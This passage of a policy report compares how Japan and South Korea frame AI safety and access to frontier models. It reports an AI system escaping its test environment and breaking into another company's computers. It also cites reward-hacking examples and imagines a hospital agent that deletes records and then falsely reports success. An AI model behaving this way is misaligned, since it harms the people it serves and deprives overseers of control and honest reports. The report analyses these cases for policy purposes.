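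Yamakawa proposes doing both. His 2025 strategy includes alignment and several layers of monitoring and control, and *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision* keeps these specifically to prevent AIs from betraying people. So few people work on the subject that the programme is unlikely to have diverted much effort so far.

The chapter's plans are harder to reconcile with that answer. Under its timetable for the immune system, humans make the decisions in 2026 and 2027, the system deals with known threats by itself from 2027, and it reaches nearly full autonomy between 2032 and 2035. By then it would also watch for catastrophic actions by humans. People would be deliberately handing over control to a network of AIs that could isolate other systems. They would face the alignment problem again, because they would need to be confident that the network itself was aligned.

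The claims are also hard to test. Inoue concedes that nobody can empirically validate scenarios about superintelligence, including Bostrom's. Researchers can still test smaller claims, such as whether norms among today's agents survive when one agent becomes much stronger than the rest. If the stronger agent usually abandoned those norms, the case for the fourth premise would be much weaker.

### Similar ideas in English

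The manifesto credits Japan's tradition of welcoming robots as companions, and Yamakawa expects that Japanese culture has influenced his thinking. But others have proposed much the same thing in English. *How Humanity Might Co-Exist with Artificial Superintelligence* (AuthorX1, 2015) describes four ways humanity might survive alongside superintelligence, one of them an "uncomfortable symbiosis". *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) is a letter asking future AIs to be kind to life from Earth, a simple attempt to influence what they value. Using one AI to monitor another is also common in English-language safety research, usually with people in charge.

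Some recent proposals resemble the Japanese one but keep humans in a stronger position. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) proposes that humans and superintelligence adapt their values to each other and, like the Japanese manifesto, acknowledges that harmony is not guaranteed. But it calls for a superintelligence that stays "fundamentally human-centric", while the manifesto puts humans and AIs on equal terms. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, written in Shanghai, Chakraborty (2026) rejects obedience as the basis of robot ethics and proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which cooperation would depend on rules.

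*Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) also applies the idea to a current problem, political polarisation caused by algorithms that maximise engagement. The paper, whose contributors come from institutions including Kyoto University, ALIGN and the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that controlling AI from one side is a poor way to deal with this polarisation. Researchers could check that claim on existing social networks.

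## How much say do the two countries have over frontier AI built abroad?

Japan and South Korea have influenced what frontier developers promise in public, but they have little say over which models those developers release or who may use them. No public agreement entitles either country's safety institute to test an American model before its release. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models. Japanese banks and Korean chipmakers that had just gained access lost it without warning, and could regain it only when the US government reversed its decision.

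### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process while chairing the G7 in 2023. On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions for developers, including testing models before and after release, reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, guarding model weights against theft, and finding ways to mark AI output, such as watermarks. The dangers developers should look for include loss-of-control risks, such as models that copy themselves or train other models. Most of the other actions concern misuse and good management.

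For more than a year, outsiders had no easy way to tell who was following the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which developers answer a standard questionnaire. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. The first 20 reports appeared in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did Japanese companies including NTT, NEC, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. Meta, xAI and South Korea's large developers did not.

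The reports make companies easier to compare because every company answers the same questions. But a developer can report that it red-teams its models without revealing what the red team found, and the American companies that took part were already publishing documents about their testing. There is no public record of a developer delaying or changing a model because of the Hiroshima code.

The process has had a clearer effect on governments. When Japan launched a "Friends Group" in May 2024, 49 countries and regions joined, including South Korea. Japan also based its guidelines under the AI Promotion Act on norms from the process. In the second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office promises to expand the process, use the Friends Group to work with Southeast Asian and other developing countries, and host an AI summit "at an early date".

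### The promises made in Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of the European Union and ten countries, including Japan, adopted the Seoul Declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. They also agreed to link their safety institutes.

The companies made more specific promises. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or release the model.

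The dates of the frameworks suggest that the Seoul summit led some companies to publish them. The American evaluator METR counted 12 published frameworks by late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Those six companies are unlikely to have chosen that month independently. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework.

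A framework's value still depends on its contents, which the company can rewrite. Naver, for example, dropped the instruction not to release the most dangerous systems from the second version of its framework.

Under the commitments, companies may also keep some information from the public if it is commercially sensitive or could increase risk. They should still share the details with trusted bodies, and the text gives their "respective home governments" as an example. For OpenAI, that is the US government. The commitments gave neither Japan nor South Korea, which hosted the summit, a claim to see what an American company keeps private.

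### The network of institutes

The international network of safety institutes grew out of the Seoul agreement. Nine countries and the European Union attended its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, where South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The South Korean and Japanese institutes have since translated tasks and graded answers for the network's joint multilingual tests, which Singapore led.

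In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes the work fairly well, since the members mostly compare testing methods. It also drops the word "safety", as the American and British institutes have done, though the Japanese and Korean institutes have kept it in their names.

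A month later J-AISI and the Cabinet Office held a forum in Hiroshima. J-AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ* lists talks by other countries' institutes and companies on the first day and a closed meeting on the second. The forum gave Japan a chance to set the agenda and meet the people who test AI in other countries.

Membership in the network does not give an institute any right to access a company's models. In the ten-language test, the members used two open-weight models that anyone could download. The network can help J-AISI and K-AISI become better testers, but each has to arrange its own access to the models that matter most.

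### What the agreements with developers provide

J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and another with OpenAI on 29 May 2026, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic described its memorandum as a way to work together on evaluation methods. Few details of either memorandum's terms are public.

K-AISI's memorandum with OpenAI followed on 16 June 2026. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) summarises what the two sides agreed to do:

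- share knowledge about evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses of AI
- exchange technical information, so that evaluations reflect the Korean language and Korean society
- work on assessment standards that other countries could also use

South Korea's science ministry presented the country as the fourth whose institute had an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. The American and British institutes have tested models before release, but the published terms of the Japanese and Korean agreements don't mention such testing.

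Later events also suggest that Japan and South Korea have limited access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of red teaming in the weeks before the company launched its model Fable 5. It lists the US government, Britain's institute and unnamed private organisations as participants. It does not mention J-AISI, which had signed its memorandum more than seven months earlier. In November, K-AISI's director, Kim Myuhng-ju, still described access to unreleased models as the main unsolved problem.

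An unpublished clause could in principle allow early testing. If one exists, neither institute has announced a result from it.

### How Japan and South Korea got access to Mythos

In spring 2026, both governments were mainly trying to use Claude Mythos rather than test it for safety. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic at first offered it only to about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing. Members could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before criminals had a similar tool.

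Japan's access came partly through the US government. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, on 12 May that Japan would get access to Mythos within two weeks. On 29 May OpenAI's chief strategy officer told Katayama that the company would give some Japanese financial institutions its GPT-5.5-Cyber model "in coordination with the U.S. government", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). J-AISI's memorandum with OpenAI dates from the same day.

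On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reports that they included the Japanese government and several financial institutions. The Korean members were Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), according to *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"* (서, 2026). South Korea had therefore obtained the model for defending computer networks, but its safety institute, K-AISI, was not among the members and still had no way to examine it.

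### Eighteen days in June

About a week later, Anthropic released two new models. Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations, and Fable 5, which had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, was for the general public. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive requiring it to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, which it did.

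The reasons are still disputed. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details, but officials seemed worried about a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access.

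*미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄* (최, 2026) reports that the Korean members had been in the programme for about ten days and had barely begun to use the model. The immediate damage was therefore small. The science ministry said it was checking the facts, including with Anthropic, and discussing a response in a group led by the president's Office of National Security.

Katayama gave a fuller answer on 16 June, according to the Financial Services Agency's English transcript. She did not consider the interruption itself a major issue, because Japan was still setting up its tests. She was more concerned that both models had been available worldwide for three days, which might have increased the danger to Japanese banks. Japan had asked the United States whether the danger had increased, but four days after the directive it had no precise official explanation. Katayama said the government had to allow for the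 worst case.

Katayama's answer shows that, without independent testing, Japan could not determine for itself whether a public model had made its financial system less safe, even though it was an American ally with early access to Mythos. If J-AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, it might at least have been able to tell her whether Anthropic's account was plausible.

If Washington controlled what companies could disclose, Katayama wanted it to give Japan the best terms it offered anyone. She also wanted to speed up tests with a second developer she called "Company B", evidently OpenAI. On 24 June she met executives of Google's parent company, and Jiji Press' *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google’s Advanced AI Tool* (2026) reports that Japan's three largest banks had become eligible to use one of Google's advanced AI tools. Japan was reducing its dependence on Anthropic,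 but every alternative was also American.

The US government lifted the controls in two stages. In late June it let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Foreign members had to wait. On 30 June the Commerce Department told the company it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. There is no clear public record of when each Japanese and Korean member got Mythos back.

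The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. As a result, the company will give American authorities its frontier models to review before release. Japan and South Korea gained no such right, although the suspension had also affected their organisations.

Bove also reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Researchers use the word differently, but they have never agreed on whose intentions an aligned model should follow. Alignment with American interests, as Lutnick described it, gives little reassurance to a bank in Tokyo.

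### Sovereign AI and Project YATA-Shield

In South Korea, the suspension strengthened the familiar case for sovereign AI by giving it an example. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI policy, told Nam's readers that access could disappear at any time, so the country should cooperate with others and also build its own capabilities. The national model contest was already a year old by then. The 4.7 trillion won frontier programme, which the government set out in October, is a much larger attempt than the contest to build domestic capabilities.

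Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, doubted that domestic models could replace the leading foreign ones and thought South Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to become a partner that Washington trusts. This plan is more realistic in the short term, because American developers need Korean memory chips now, whereas a competitive Korean model may never arrive. But South Korea also depends on the United States. It wants 10,000 Nvidia processors for its frontier programme, and Samsung and SK hynix would lose sales if the government withheld memory chips, so chips are probably more useful for winning goodwill than for making threats.

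The Japanese government makes a similar argument in its second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet Office published in July, two weeks after the controls ended. Under what the plan calls "open AI Sovereignty", Japan would avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company, for instance by running several models side by side, and would make itself indispensable to others through semiconductors, materials, equipment and industrial data. It would put the most effort into government, defence and critical infrastructure, where losing access to a model would do the most harm. GENAI, the service for government employees, is supposed to let them switch between models.

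If a ministry runs its document system on models from three different American companies, a dispute with a single company, such as the one in June, would not shut the system down, but a directive covering American frontier models in general could. To guard against that, the ministry would need a Japanese or open-weight model that was good enough for the job.

Project YATA-Shield is Japan's cybersecurity package for a time when attackers have strong AI. Under the plan, the government warns operators of critical infrastructure, starts protective measures in finance before extending them to other fields, and trains more specialists. It also uses frontier models to search for weaknesses in its own systems. J-AISI is to collect information on how good different models are at cyberattacks and to run its own evaluations.

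The package makes sense as defence because once officials repair a flaw, attackers can't exploit it, whichever model they use. But the strongest tools for finding flaws are American, so YATA-Shield makes access to them more important. During the June suspension, Japanese defenders lost one of their best tools while attackers could still use whatever they already had. The government evidently understood this. A week into the suspension, it released a draft of the plan that promised closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, Jiji Press reported.

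Domestic models would solve only part of the problem. They would keep services running if a foreign supplier withdrew, but Japanese and Korean officials could not use them to find out what an unreleased American or Chinese model could do to their power grids, or whether its developer could control it.

### Cooperation between Japan and South Korea

The two countries face nearly the same problem but have only recently begun to work on it together. On 5 February 2026, officials from their foreign ministries held their first working-level meeting on AI in Tokyo. They discussed national policies, AI for robots, and cooperation in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the Hiroshima AI Process, according to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries’ AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026), published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They agreed to meet regularly. The ministry's account does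 not mention access to frontier models, which was not yet a crisis.

The safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants. J-AISI had been open for more than two and a half years by then, and 春夏冬 notes that its foreign partners had mainly been the British and American institutes and American developers. On the first day, the Koreans presented their policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese described their work on healthcare, robotics and data. The second day covered testing in different languages and cultures. J-AISI explained its benchmark project, JAI-Trust, and K-AISI presented its red teaming of models that handle images and sound as well as text.

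That last subject is a good candidate for joint work because J-AISI's worked example covers only text. With so few staff, the institutes could also save time by dividing up tests that both would otherwise run. But they announced no signed agreement, joint project or date for another workshop.

The two institutes might also be more likely to get access to unreleased models if they asked together. A developer that sees little reason to prepare a model for one small institute might do it for two, particularly if they offered a single set of tests in Korean and Japanese. Neither institute has proposed this publicly.

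### Can countries shape the rules without seeing the models?

Japan and South Korea are often called middle powers, meaning countries that cannot dominate a field but have enough money, industry and diplomatic weight to influence it. Optimists think they can do this through norms. The best evidence is the Seoul summit, which South Korea co-hosted although it had no frontier developer. The summit gave companies a deadline that several of them met, and a version of their commitments is now law in California. A host can choose who attends and what the draft says, and a company may be embarrassed to be the only one that refuses to sign.

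Sceptics can reply that outsiders need access to an unreleased model to tell whether a company is keeping its promises about it. If a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack, someone has to test the model, and the developer has an interest in a reassuring result. On this view, a country that writes norms but cannot test models has to trust the company or the company's government. Katayama took a similar position in June.

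A country can check some of a foreign developer's claims by testing its models after release. Tests such as J-AISI's of GLM-5.3 can reveal that those claims were wrong, and they can influence the developer's next release even though they come too late for the last one.

Testing after release works worst for the most dangerous models, because their developers may never release them publicly. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reports that in October 2026 Britain's AI minister said the country's institute had access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the company was withholding from the public over safety concerns. J-AISI and K-AISI could wait indefinitely for a public version of such a model.

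Britain's experience also suggests that a country needs skill at testing AI to get early access to foreign models, but that skill alone isn't enough. Britain's institute is far larger than the Japanese and Korean ones, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Britain the best in the world at testing AI. Even so, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with Britain until American authorities had assessed them. Britain kept its early access only after working on the matter with the US government.

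J-AISI and K-AISI would therefore probably need consent from both the developer and Washington to test a frontier American model. New domestic powers would help them get the developer's consent. South Korea's AI Basic Act already covers foreign companies, and Japan's planned amendment would let officials demand information from them. But these are mainly powers to obtain documents, and neither could force a company to hand over a model against an American export directive. Even if Anthropic had promised J-AISI early access to Fable in its 2025 memorandum, it would still have had to lock out the Japanese testers on 12 June.

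## Where do Korean and Japanese framings differ from English-language ones, and why?

Korean and Japanese officials worry mainly about harm AI causes when companies and public bodies use it, and they treat safety as a way to increase adoption. English-language alignment researchers worry first about the model itself and about losing control of a more capable one. Economic policy and dependence on foreign models explain much of the difference. Institutions explain most of the rest, including why the two countries' laws differ from each other, while culture explains less than many people assume.

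### Four points of comparison

The table below compares official positions in the two countries with English-language alignment research. The South Korean column draws on the AI Basic Act, statements from the Korea AI Safety Institute (K-AISI), including *Release of the Third AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026), and *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028. The Japanese column draws on the second AI Basic Plan.

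The English-language column gives the view of researchers who prioritize the risk of extinction. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* includes a blunt version from an expert who objected that a survey's questions assumed humans would still exist. The expert, who was answering the survey, thought that human extinction or complete loss of power could be more likely than not.

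| | English-language alignment research | South Korean officials | Japanese officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm comes first? | Extinction, whose prevention should be "an overriding priority" | Under the AI Basic Act, serious harm to life, physical safety or basic rights | "Technical risks, social risks, and national security risks" |
| Who is responsible? | The developer, which should withhold a model it cannot make safe | "AI business operators", meaning developers and the companies that build services on their models | Everyone who develops or uses AI, with people "retaining responsibility" for decisions |
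| What is the remedy? | Give the model the right goals, and test it before release | Legal duties, since K-AISI now sees safety as a matter of "formal governance and public accountability" | "Responsible agile governance", which officials keep revising |
| How should humans and AI relate? | Humans stay in control | AI is a "key means" (핵심 수단) of growth, though K-AISI also plans "strategies for coexistence" | "A society where humans and AI collaborate" |

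Comparing officials with researchers exaggerates the national difference. Officials in Washington and London also talk about growth and security, and both governments have dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In Japan, the symbiosis approach starts from concern about loss of control, as English-language alignment research does. Governments therefore differ less than the table suggests, and so do alignment researchers.

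Opinion is also split within each column. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) because they suspected that "a few powerful voices" dominated the public debate. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and that this concern did not make the top ten. That figure counts only main worries, so a researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction might still name misinformation, which is already happening. But it shows that the first column describes a minority of the people who build and study AI.

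In South Korea, people disagree mostly about whom to protect. Civic groups want rights for people affected by AI, such as job applicants, while the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) has concentrated on the customers of AI companies. The Korea AI Safety Institute's plans include alignment, but it lists bias and explainability first, then cybersecurity and deepfakes, and then long-term risks.

The Japanese government has not settled what human responsibility should mean. In a footnote to the plan, the Cabinet Office lists three ideas under discussion:

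- **Human in the loop:** a person takes part directly as the AI carries out a task.
- **Human on the loop:** a person designs and monitors the process but leaves the work to the AI.
- **Human in the lead:** a person controls the AI as a tool and keeps the initiative.

An office that lets an AI agent pay its bills could use any of the three. Under the first, an employee approves each payment. Under the second, the employee sets a limit and watches for unusual payments. The third is vaguer, because an employee could "lead" by choosing what to buy and never look at the payments. All three assume that people remain in charge, so none of the government's options includes the equal terms that the symbiosis manifesto proposes.

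### What the public thinks

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on 25 countries, provides the best comparison of public opinion. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, with telephone interviews in South Korea and Japan, and 5,023 Americans that June.

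| | South Korea | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 16% | 28% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 61% | 55% | 38% |
| More excited than concerned | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Had heard or read a lot about AI | 21% | 53% | 47% |
| Trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively | 55% | 41% | 44% |

South Korea had the smallest share of mainly concerned people of any country in the survey. It and Israel were the only countries where excited people outnumbered concerned ones. The American figures have barely changed since. In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

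Japan had the largest share of people who had heard a lot about AI. But Koskinen, AI Safety Tokyo's director, claims that AI risks, especially existential ones, are "almost unheard of" among Japanese politicians and the general public. If that is right, many people in Japan have heard a lot about AI but little about its risks.

South Koreans worry about AI more than Pew's middle answer suggests. In *2025년 인공지능 인식조사*, Hankook Research (2025) polled 1,000 South Korean adults online from 27 to 30 June 2025 and asked how far they felt each of six emotions about recent advances in AI. Respondents could report several emotions, and 79 percent felt anticipation while 60 percent felt fear. 81 percent agreed that AI would become a new engine of economic growth, but 77 percent agreed that it would bring more invasion of privacy, 68 percent a wider gap between rich and poor, and 59 percent a decline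 in human abilities. Half thought the country was badly prepared for the problems AI would cause, and 23 percent thought it was well prepared.

Polls from 2026 suggest that South Koreans worry most about work. Ipsos (2026) found that 74 percent were excited about AI, but only 14 percent expected it to improve the job market and 55 percent expected it to make things worse. In S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), two-thirds of South Korean internet users thought AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half of Americans. Finejin's *78% of S. Korean workers fear AI will worsen inequality* reports that 83.3 percent wanted a stronger social safety net to prepare for AI's effects.

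Many South Koreans are also concerned about AI-driven online abuse. In a government poll from September to November 2025, 89.4 percent of teenagers and 87.6 percent of adults considered it serious, according to Eastern Mirror's *Over 80 pc of South Korean teens, adults concerned*. The question covered only abuse, so the results don't show how people would rank it against other dangers.

The Japanese seem both less excited and less nervous about AI than people in most of the region, according to Ipsos. Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) reports that 24.9 percent thought more advanced AI would replace their friends and families, while 65.1 percent did not. Only 30.8 percent said they used generative AI.

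There is no clear public record of a Korean or Japanese poll that asks about human extinction or loss of control. MSIT came closest in a 2024 online survey of 765 people, where 18.5 percent named harm from malfunctions and other technical errors as a potential risk. A malfunction could mean anything from a wrong answer to a runaway system, so this figure is weak evidence of concern about either. Daum News' *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks* reports that 57.3 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. Pollsters have mostly offered people the harms that officials already discuss, so we can't tell whether the public agrees with officials about which harms come first.

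### Culture

A common explanation is that Japan's animist tradition, in which objects can have spirits, and its friendly fictional robots lead Japanese people to see AI as a possible companion, while Westerners expect it to rebel. Japanese supporters of the symbiosis approach have said similar things about themselves.

Animism is probably not the main reason for Japanese attitudes, because Japan does not stand out in the polls. South Koreans were less concerned than the Japanese, which Japanese tradition cannot explain. Germany's answers, which few people would attribute to animism, were almost identical to Japan's: 29 percent were more concerned than excited, 53 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 17 percent were more excited than concerned.

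The age gap also counts against the explanation. In Japan, 38 percent of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 14 percent of those under 35. If an old tradition made people comfortable with AI, older people should be at least as comfortable as the young. Robot fiction could have influenced the young more, but young people were less concerned than older people in most of the countries surveyed.

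American opinion also changed faster than a culture does. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Much of today's gap between the United States and Japan may therefore be only a few years old.

Within Japan, familiarity does seem to matter. Tanibe's (2026) survey of how the Japanese public perceives AI risks, *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, found that people who felt close to AI were more accepting of the use of data. But people can come to feel close to AI by using it at work every day. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* links scepticism about AI to economic insecurity, and notes that people in Japan are more pessimistic about their economic future than people elsewhere in Asia. On this account, the Japanese are not especially at ease with AI.

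None of these polls covered robots or superintelligence, so they cannot rule out that Japanese people feel a special warmth towards robots with faces. Culture also better explains how a small group of thinkers, such as the supporters of the symbiosis approach, chooses its words. But K-AISI also writes about coexistence, and people have made similar proposals in English.

The two laws are also a problem for the cultural explanation. If being comfortable with AI led to light regulation, South Korea should have the lighter law, but its law includes fines and Japan's does not.

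### Ageing and industrial policy

The economic explanation fits what officials write. Japan's Cabinet Office argues that AI can do the most good in Japan "precisely because" the country has problems such as labour shortages. South Korea's Action Plan describes the country as at a crossroads that will decide whether its economy returns to growth. An official who sees AI as a replacement for missing workers will worry about anything that stops a hospital or factory from adopting it, including public distrust. This is why safety and adoption often appear together in Japanese and Korean documents, while an alignment researcher may see them as opposed.

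Official hopes for AI are large compared with the official forecast. A Japanese government projection is that AI will raise the growth rate of total factor productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital) by 0.2 percentage points. If that lasted for ten years, output would be about 2 percent higher than without it. This would help, but would not by itself make up for a shrinking workforce.

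The economic explanation fits official framings much better than public feeling, because ordinary workers do not necessarily share the officials' reasoning. A national labour shortage does not reassure someone whose own job a program could do, and two-thirds of South Korean internet users think a program could do theirs.

Industrial ambition may help explain why South Korea and Japan regulate AI lightly. South Korea wants to be one of the world's three leading AI powers, and Japan wants to be the country where AI is easiest to develop and use. Governments with such aims tend to see a strict law as a handicap. Ageing alone does not explain light regulation, because Germany and Italy have older populations than South Korea and both apply the EU's AI Act, which is much stricter than the Korean law.

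This also partly explains why the two laws differ, since Japanese officials' fear of falling behind made penalties look especially unwise. The difference is shrinking, because MSIT is deferring its fines while the Japanese government drafts penalties.

### Using other countries' models

South Koreans mostly use American AI. S&P Global (2026) found in August that ChatGPT and Gemini were the two most popular tools in the country. According to Finejin, South Korea is the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, and its use of AI grew by 4.8 percentage points in six months of 2025, the biggest rise of any country in the comparison.

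In a country that mainly uses AI, people encounter its harms in finished products, such as a bank chatbot that gives bad advice or a deepfake made by a classmate. Nobody in Seoul has to decide whether to continue a training run after a model has deceived its testers, because companies in California make those decisions. It therefore makes sense for officials to regulate what happens locally, and for a company such as Naver to assess services that combine its own models with other firms'. J-AISI probably defines safety in terms of the risks from *using* AI for the same reason.

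Britain is a partial counterexample. Most of the AI people use there is also American, but the British government built its institute around the dangers of frontier models. However, Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain had researchers who could do the work and politicians willing to listen to them. A country's position therefore makes some framings more natural, but it doesn't determine which one its government adopts.

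South Korea and Japan both depend on foreign models, so that dependence can't explain why their laws differ either. Article 32 of South Korea's law sets rules for training frontier models, even though this dependence would suggest that neither country needed them. South Korea borrowed the idea from international declarations and a Californian bill.

### Who funds and who translates

Article 32 and K-AISI's account of loss of control, which follows the Seoul summit's wording, are examples of how much an idea depends on the institutions that take it up. A subject that no institution takes up can remain obscure for years. Koskinen says many Japanese decision-makers are willing to learn more about AI risks but lack enough material in Japanese, and the people who would write it are mostly unpaid.

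Koskinen believes that relatively little effort would win Japan over to AI safety, because Japanese people value caution even though they are optimistic about technology. Koskinen is raising money for that effort and so has an incentive to be optimistic. But funders could easily test the prediction by paying for a few good introductions to AI safety in Japanese and asking officials before and after what they think the main risks are.

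K-AISI's staff and South Korean university researchers can read the English-language arguments, so translation cannot fully explain the difference. A shortage of evaluators and the demands of conferences probably lead them to work on other subjects.

Institutions best explain why the two laws differ. Both countries faced the same economic pressures, but South Korea's Act came from a legislature that civic groups were pressing for binding protections, while Japan's followed the advice of a government-appointed expert group. However, "institutions" is a term broad enough to fit almost any outcome, so the explanation is more convincing when it leads to a prediction. For instance, if South Korean civic groups gain influence over the next set of amendments, protections for affected people should grow faster than duties on frontier developers.

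### Did the framings converge in 2026?

The two governments moved closer to each other, and to the UK and US, by treating frontier AI as a security issue. The change is clearest in Japan. In the second Basic Plan, published three months after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, the Cabinet Office says J-AISI should carry out "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI" to deter threats to national security. J-AISI should also be able to assess guardrails and share information in a crisis. By November, officials were drafting binding duties for providers of such models.

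There is less evidence from South Korea. The Action Plan dates from February, before the Mythos preview. Its twelve strategic areas include computing infrastructure, talent, models, "regulatory innovation", culture and defence. None has "safety" in its name, although some may well include safety measures. Since then, the president's Office of National Security has led the response to the American export controls, and a member of the National Assembly has proposed letting the state designate dangerous models. There is no clear public record of a South Korean government strategy that discusses frontier AI as a security matter at as much length as Japan's plan does.

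The shift towards security is only partly a shift towards alignment research, because most of the new measures aim to stop people from misusing models. A government could prevent all misuse and still be unprepared for a model that acts against its developer. A few proposals go beyond misuse, such as the Korean bill on AI agents and the part of the Japanese outline that covers disruption without misuse.

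The alignment problem has also reached a wider Japanese audience. In October 2026, Yoichi Onishi, a technology specialist at the broadcaster TBS, explained it with the example of an AI that is told to finish first in a marathon and might take a taxi for part of the way. The example illustrates the same idea as the boat that circled a lagoon for points. News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety* reports that the discussion also covered AI systems that improve themselves and the July incident in which an OpenAI system left its test environment and broke into another company's computers.

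In 2023, some people debating how to promote alignment in Japan thought concrete arguments would work better there than abstract ones. The TBS discussion is consistent with that view, since it relied on an everyday example and a real incident. But Americans also find examples and incidents easier to follow than a small probability of catastrophe. The main change between 2023 and 2026 was that there were more incidents to describe.

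### What the differences change in practice

Suppose an AI agent in a hospital deletes patient records to finish a tidying task quickly, then reports that everything went well. An alignment researcher would want to know why, including whether the developer's training rewarded the appearance of success and whether the agent would have behaved differently if it had known someone was watching. Answering these questions would require access to the model, and perhaps to information about how the developer trained it.

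A South Korean official would first ask whether the system counted as high-impact AI and who its operator was. If it was high-impact, the official could ask for a risk management plan, an explanation of the system's results and the records of who supervised it. A Japanese official could ask similar questions under the AI Promotion Act, but the companies would not have to answer. Both officials might find out who should have prevented the accident. Neither law requires the developer to have tested whether the model gives false reports, so the evidence the alignment researcher wants may not exist.

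The framings also affect what the institutes measure. J-AISI's benchmark subgroups follow its broad definition of safety, and K-AISI's most detailed published test was about data leaks. Neither institute has published a test for hidden goals, so good results on their tests don't show that a model is free of them.

Funding also follows the official priorities. Japan's plan supports the development and evaluation of "trustworthy AI based on Japan's culture and customs", along with robots and specialised AI for particular industries. Testing whether a Japanese model understands local manners easily fits that description, but a researcher who wants to study deception would have to present it as a question of trustworthiness. That would be reasonable, but few of the volunteers in Tokyo have the time or standing to make the case to a ministry.

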